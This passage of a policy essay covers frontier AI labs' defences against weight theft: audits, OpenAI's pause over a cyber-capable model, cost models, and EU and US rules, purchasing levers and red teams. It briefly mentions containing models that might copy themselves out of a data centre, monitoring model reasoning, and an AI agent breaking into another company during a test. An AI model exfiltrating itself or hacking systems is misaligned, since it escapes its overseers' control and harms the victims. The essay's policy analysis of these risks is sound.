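- In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This happened on the day the company began releasing the model to a limited set of users.

None of these incidents is known to have exposed a model's weights, and none seems to have required a state's resources. They resemble the slips that RAND's experts described when discussing algorithmic insights. A domestic competitor could have learned from the exposed source code as easily as a foreign government could.

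### Who checks the promises

OpenAI says independent auditors examine its security under two widely used standards, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that the company has a proper system for managing information security. Business customers often ask suppliers for both, so a lab has a commercial reason to pay for them.

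These audits can find a neglected access list or an untrained employee, but they don't show whether a company could resist an intelligence service with a year and $10 million to spend. A lab could pass both audits and still be well below SL4.

About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the reviewers won't assess how safe the results are. It also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. A report must get an outside review if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of it. They will judge Anthropic's account of its security rather than test it by trying to break in.

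Google DeepMind says that Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. It doesn't commit to publishing the results.

None of these labs promises a public, independent audit against RAND's levels. Such an audit would be difficult, since a detailed report would help attackers and only people with experience of state hacking could do it well. But a lab could publish the overall result and keep the details private. Publishing results would make the competitor clauses more useful. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only when it has strong evidence of them, and at present even a competitor that wanted to provide that evidence would have trouble doing so.

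### Which threats led labs to slow down

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI made several security decisions that delayed its own work. The first concerned Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

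OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of the model's reasoning during training and tests. OpenAI was responding to what the model itself might be able to do, and did not name a foreign government or a competitor as the reason.

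In its next announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed further changes to the evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face breach, which didn't involve Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

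These decisions partly kept a promise. OpenAI had written in its Preparedness Framework that a model at the Critical level would need extra protection during development, even if customers couldn't use it. But it had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and linked to the announcement of the framework's 2025 version, so Astra had apparently reached that level before the update was finished.

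Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, presumably giving up some new features. The move also followed concern about what its models could do and how they behaved. The number of engineers moved doesn't show how much better Anthropic now protects its weights, because reliability and privacy work mainly benefits customers.

#### A third reason to spend on security

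Neither theft by foreign states nor competition at home explains these decisions well. States had wanted the labs' models for years, and no lab had announced a comparable pause. Competition should have discouraged a pause, since other labs could use the time to catch up.

Fear of theft may still have played some part. A model that can break into well-defended systems would be very useful to an intelligence service, and OpenAI did strengthen the protection of Astra's weights. But encrypting weights is only one of the measures it listed, and most of the others are at least as useful for containing a model as for preventing theft.

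One possible explanation is that a lab bears a much larger share of the damage when its own model causes harm than when a state secretly copies the weights. If an AI agent breaks into another company during a test, the victim can find out whose agent it was, and the lab may then face lawsuits, official investigations and worried customers. The labs haven't explained their decisions this way, and what the models could do may also have frightened their leaders.

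Security bought for this reason can also hinder foreign states. Suppose the lab in the Gordon–Loeb example would lose $5 billion if one of its models caused a public disaster, and the chance of that is 30% without extra security. Suppose also that α, which measures how much protection each dollar buys, is 0.01 when amounts are in millions. The lab would do best to spend about $287 million, which would cut the chance of a disaster to about 8%. If all that spending also worked against the state, but at the state's lower α of 0.002, the state's chance of stealing the model would fall from 30% to about 19%, even though the lab wouldn't have spent anything to stop the state alone.

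Measures that stop a model from escaping only partly overlap with those that stop people from stealing it. Restricting outgoing traffic from a data centre makes it harder both for a model to copy itself out and for a hacker to remove the weights, but monitoring a model's reasoning does nothing to stop a bribed employee.

OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September. In a statement on 30 November, it said it had done so despite losing ground to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The loss is self-reported, and OpenAI gave no figure for it. The company called for leading developers to adopt shared standards and prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new level of capability, so that careful companies don't suffer commercially. A company that has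 already paid for stronger safeguards would benefit if its competitors had to pay for them too. The proposal may still be sound, because a lab that secures its models alone gets the worst result in the two-lab game.

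## Rules, purchasing and government help that change the incentives

A lab that spends little on keeping foreign states out may be responding sensibly to its own costs and losses, so a government that wants better security has to change those incentives. It can make weak security more expensive for the lab or strong security cheaper. It can also get competing labs to improve their security together, so that none falls behind by going first.

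Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of doing this for RAND. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few of them worked at AI labs at the time. They also studied American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. The options are:

- **Mandatory standards.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, and a regulator would inspect them.
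- **Authorisation for federal use.** Labs would have to meet security standards before government agencies could use their models.
- **Industry certification.** A group of labs would agree on standards, hire outside auditors and publish the names of members that failed.
- **Voluntary collaboration.** The government would share intelligence and expertise with labs but leave each lab to choose its own security.

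| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of rule protects best, because they found too little public data on how secure companies are under existing rules.

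The security rating also depends on how many labs an option covers. The mandatory standards in the study aim for roughly SL3 to SL4, while authorisation for federal use would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret data. The mandatory standards still get the higher rating, because a lab could avoid the SL5 requirement by not selling to the agencies that require it.

### Making weak security more expensive

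A government could fine a lab for a theft only if somebody discovered it. Suppose the lab in the Gordon–Loeb example has annual revenue of $50 billion and would be fined 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, if a state stole its weights and the theft was discovered. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected fine is $300 million, which raises the lab's own expected loss from a theft from $500 million to $800 million. The lab would still spend nothing on stopping the state, because the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by only 48 cents.

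A fine for failing an inspection doesn't have this problem. Cutting the state's chance of success from 30% to 10% would cost the lab $1 billion and reduce the lab's expected losses by $100 million, so the lab would comply if the expected fine for not complying were above $900 million. A $1.5 billion fine would be enough if inspectors had a better than 60% chance of catching a violation, but a $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if they always caught it.

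Mitch and colleagues suggest penalties for the worst violations that start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day until the lab fixes the problem. At that rate, the penalty would reach $900 million in about six months. They also suggest capping fines at a share of revenue such as 2%, which for this lab would be $1 billion. The regulator in their proposal could also suspend training or releases, which a lab in a close race might fear more than a fine.

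Liability and insurance could also add to the lab's losses. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recommends that legislators clarify who is liable when someone misuses an AI model or a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, and that governments support a market in AI insurance. An insurer could charge less to a lab with good security. But an unnoticed theft doesn't lead to a claim, so insurers may have little reason to ask for defences against the attackers who are hardest to detect.

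### Using the government's purchasing power

Governments can also reward security by buying only from labs that provide it. CNAS expects government and business customers to be more cautious than consumers. But a lab can decline government work if the conditions cost too much. In the example above, federal contracts would have to bring the lab more than $900 million in extra profit to pay for the stronger defences. Customers also have no direct influence over a model that a lab keeps for its own research, which could be the one states most want to steal.

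Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services, even though the developers don't have to apply the full set of federal controls to the systems where they build them. The government's data may then be well protected while the lab's own copy of the weights is not.

A national security memorandum of 6 June 2026 might narrow that gap. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the memorandum requires rigorous testing and security measures for AI systems across the national security agencies. It also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the administration's policy, even if their security is sound. In a dispute that began in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to stop the military from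 using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A lab that fears losing contracts over unrelated disputes has less reason to pay for security to win them.

#### What happened with defence contractors

The rules for American defence contractors show what a government can achieve through its contracts. Like AI labs, these companies hold information that foreign intelligence services want. Their contracts require those that handle sensitive defence information to follow cybersecurity standards. The Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own compliance.

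In 2019, auditors found that a sample of contractors didn't consistently follow the rules. Mitch and colleagues list failures such as not using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The missing precautions were basic, far below what SL4 would require. The companies had a financial incentive to claim compliance, and until the audits they had little reason to expect anyone to check.

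The department then changed the system so that, under the second version of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, many contractors need an independent assessment to remain eligible for contracts. That should make false claims harder, but it isn't clear how much the change has reduced theft by states.

The case also shows the limits of purchasing power. A frontier lab with many business and consumer customers can refuse Pentagon conditions that a company working mainly for the Pentagon could hardly turn down.

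### What the law requires

The European Union requires labs to meet a certain level of security, while California and New York mainly require them to describe their security measures and follow them.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 doesn't specify which attackers the protection has to stop.

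The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop, which must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". A commercial rival would fall into the first group. A lab has to plan for foreign states only if it expects them to attack, though a frontier lab would struggle to argue that it doesn't.

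Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights, to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days of learning of them. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

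California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That wording covers employees, rivals and states, but the law sets no minimum level of security against any of them, so a developer could honestly describe modest security and still comply.

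SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intelligence service that secretly copied a model might cause neither for years, so this rule does little to reveal such thefts.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach but has higher penalties for repeated violations.

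| Law | Attackers covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The Act names none; the Code names non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the lab expects | Provide adequate security | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Internal or external parties | Publish security practices and follow them | $1 million per violation |
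| New York's RAISE Act | Internal or external parties | Publish security practices and follow them | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are far smaller than the cost of defending a model against a foreign state. The laws may still have an effect, because a lab that breaks its own published framework risks embarrassment as well as a fine. But a lab worried about this can write a vaguer framework.

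### Voluntary federal measures

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it doesn't require labs to prevent theft. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Labs can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

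The order calls for cybersecurity and protection against insiders when the government has access to a model, but it doesn't set a similar standard for the lab's own servers.

Outsiders can't easily tell what labs are asked to do under the resulting framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a 9 September letter to Trump from a coalition of advocates, objected to the confidential process and urged him to publish the framework.

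On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to:

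- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give an internal team responsibility for checking that these controls work
- have an independent outsider assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process

None of the four commitments mentions stealing weights. The accord's reference to cybersecurity is about the danger that a model could help people hack or could break into systems by itself. This fits the pauses in the summer of 2026, when labs reacted more strongly to what their own models might do than to theft.

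The outside assessments could still help if companies chose to include their defences against theft. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or require a particular testing method, so one company's assessment may be much harder to pass than another's. Trump also signed an executive order that day directing the government to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. That definition could determine which companies a later law covers, and the accord's signatories accept that turning their commitments into law may make sense.

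### Help that governments are best placed to give

A government can reduce what labs spend on security by paying for some of it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that AI labs working on the most dangerous models should have military-grade security, including government-audited data centres. He describes the government's spending as a "strategic co-investment" and thinks it would also strengthen the labs financially.

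The government might have to pay a very large share of the cost. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the first dollar spent against a foreign state saves the lab 30 cents, so the government would have to pay more than 70% before the lab bought anything. To get the lab to spend the $2.24 billion that the public loss justifies, the government would have to pay 99%, because the lab bears only 1% of the harm.

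#### Classified intelligence

Some government help is valuable because labs couldn't buy it. An intelligence agency may know which states are targeting AI labs and how they break in. It can share this with lab employees who have security clearances, or send a declassified summary to everyone who needs it.

Mitch and colleagues found that the government's existing efforts to share information with companies often disappoint. Their interviewees said that the information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. One person in the industry thought the government shared too much technical detail that companies could find on their own and too little analysis that could guide executives.

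A warning about a particular vulnerability could be more useful to a lab than better analysis, because the lab may be able to fix the vulnerability inexpensively. Better analysis would not necessarily lead a lab to spend more, since the hypothetical lab would still spend nothing if it learned that an attack was twice as likely.

#### Staff vetting

Governments can also check job applicants against records that companies can't see. The United States used to screen workers at high-risk chemical plants against a terrorist watchlist. According to Mitch and colleagues, the screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants. The legal authority for the wider chemical security programme expired in 2023.

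A similar programme could check AI researchers for links to foreign intelligence services. The government could give some researchers full security clearances, but normally only US citizens can get them, and AI labs depend heavily on researchers born abroad. A narrower check could include foreign nationals, though the government would need new legal powers to run it. The agency that handles clearances already has a backlog. Incomplete or outdated records could lead a lab to reject an innocent person, and a recruit with a clean record could still agree to spy later.

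#### Testing by state-level teams

A "red team" tests a company's defences by attacking them the way a real adversary would. Some government red teams can use classified intelligence to copy the methods of particular states. They may also have more time than commercial teams. The US cybersecurity agency CISA spent about eight months attacking one federal agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months.

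These tests probably provide the best available evidence of whether a lab could resist a state, but there may not be enough people to run them. Military red teams are short of staff, and CISA's red team lost personnel in early 2025. Labs may also hesitate to let officials into their networks, because the officials would see valuable secrets and might respond to any weakness with new regulations. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the lab's defenders know what the attackers are doing.

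Arnold supports a bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, that would have the NSA write a security guide for highly sensitive AI systems. The guide would save each lab from working out the same defences on its own. It would have less effect on a lab that already knows what to do but doesn't want to pay for it.

### Getting competitors to move together

Voluntary standards can become mandatory, as they did in the American electricity industry. Utilities share power, so one badly run company can cause blackouts far beyond its own customers. A 1965 power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people without electricity, and the industry later created a body to set voluntary reliability standards. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies didn't fully follow them.

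The standards body asked for stronger powers, and after an even larger blackout in 2003, Congress let it penalise companies that broke the rules. This helped stop companies from leaving the work to others, but it didn't guarantee good standards. Government auditors found in 2019 that the industry's cybersecurity requirements still didn't fully cover the best practices in leading federal guidance.

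AI labs resemble utilities in that a foreign state can target whichever one is weakest. But legislators may not face similar pressure to act on model theft, because a stolen model may never attract attention the way a blackout does.

There are far fewer frontier labs than utilities, which makes them easier to inspect. A government team that tested all of them could also tell each lab whether its competitors had passed, without revealing how their defences work. That would help with one problem in the two-lab game, which is that neither lab can be confident the other is paying for security.

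#### Antitrust law

Labs that work together on this problem without the government could break antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The risk depends on what they agree to do. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, so sharing a list of addresses used by known attackers is fairly safe.

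An agreement to delay new models until every lab reaches SL4 would be riskier, because it would keep products from customers. An agreement not to hire one another's researchers might protect algorithmic insights, but it would also hold down pay and is generally illegal. A common security standard could also be risky if large labs designed it to exclude smaller ones.

Labs can't rely on a good motive as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because bidding would endanger public safety. A court might treat a narrow security standard more leniently than a ban on bidding, but labs can't be sure of that in advance.

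CNAS wants the government to clarify when AI companies can coordinate and share information on safety. Mitch and colleagues recommend that Congress make sure the legal protections for sharing cyber threat information clearly apply to AI labs. The question has become more urgent because the companies that signed the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards. The accord isn't a law, so it doesn't by itself exempt those meetings from antitrust rules.

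A legal requirement would avoid much of this uncertainty, because each lab would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

### Objections to stricter rules

Security rules can favour large companies because many of the costs are fixed. A $1 billion secure facility would take up 2% of a $50 billion budget but half of a $2 billion one. Defence contracting provides good evidence for this concern. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms see the security rules as a serious barrier, and that some have given up defence work.

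Legislators can limit the harm by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mitch and colleagues would set stricter requirements for models trained with more computing power. But a small lab could still train a dangerous model cheaply, especially as algorithms improve, and a state would have good reason to steal it. Exempting small labs therefore helps competition but does less to protect models from theft.

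Critics also worry that strict rules would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. Rules that prevent theft, however, would slow foreign labs that depend on stolen American research, so the United States could still gain on balance, as Aschenbrenner argued. Whether it would depends on how much security slows labs and how much they are leaking, and neither is known. The EU's rules avoid part of the problem because they apply to any company that offers a covered model in Europe, wherever it is based.

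A third concern is that companies will learn to pass inspections without becoming much safer. This has happened under other rules. Some tools used to scan companies that handle card payments missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update. In health care, the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while incidents and complaints rose.

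These failures had different causes, and some are easier to avoid in AI. A regulator with only a handful of labs to inspect could examine each one closely and have a red team try to steal the weights, instead of relying only on a checklist. Mitch and colleagues recommend combining specific requirements, which are easier to enforce, with broader goals that let companies adapt as threats change. A lab can still prepare for the test it expects, and stopping a government team doesn't prove that it could stop a foreign intelligence service.
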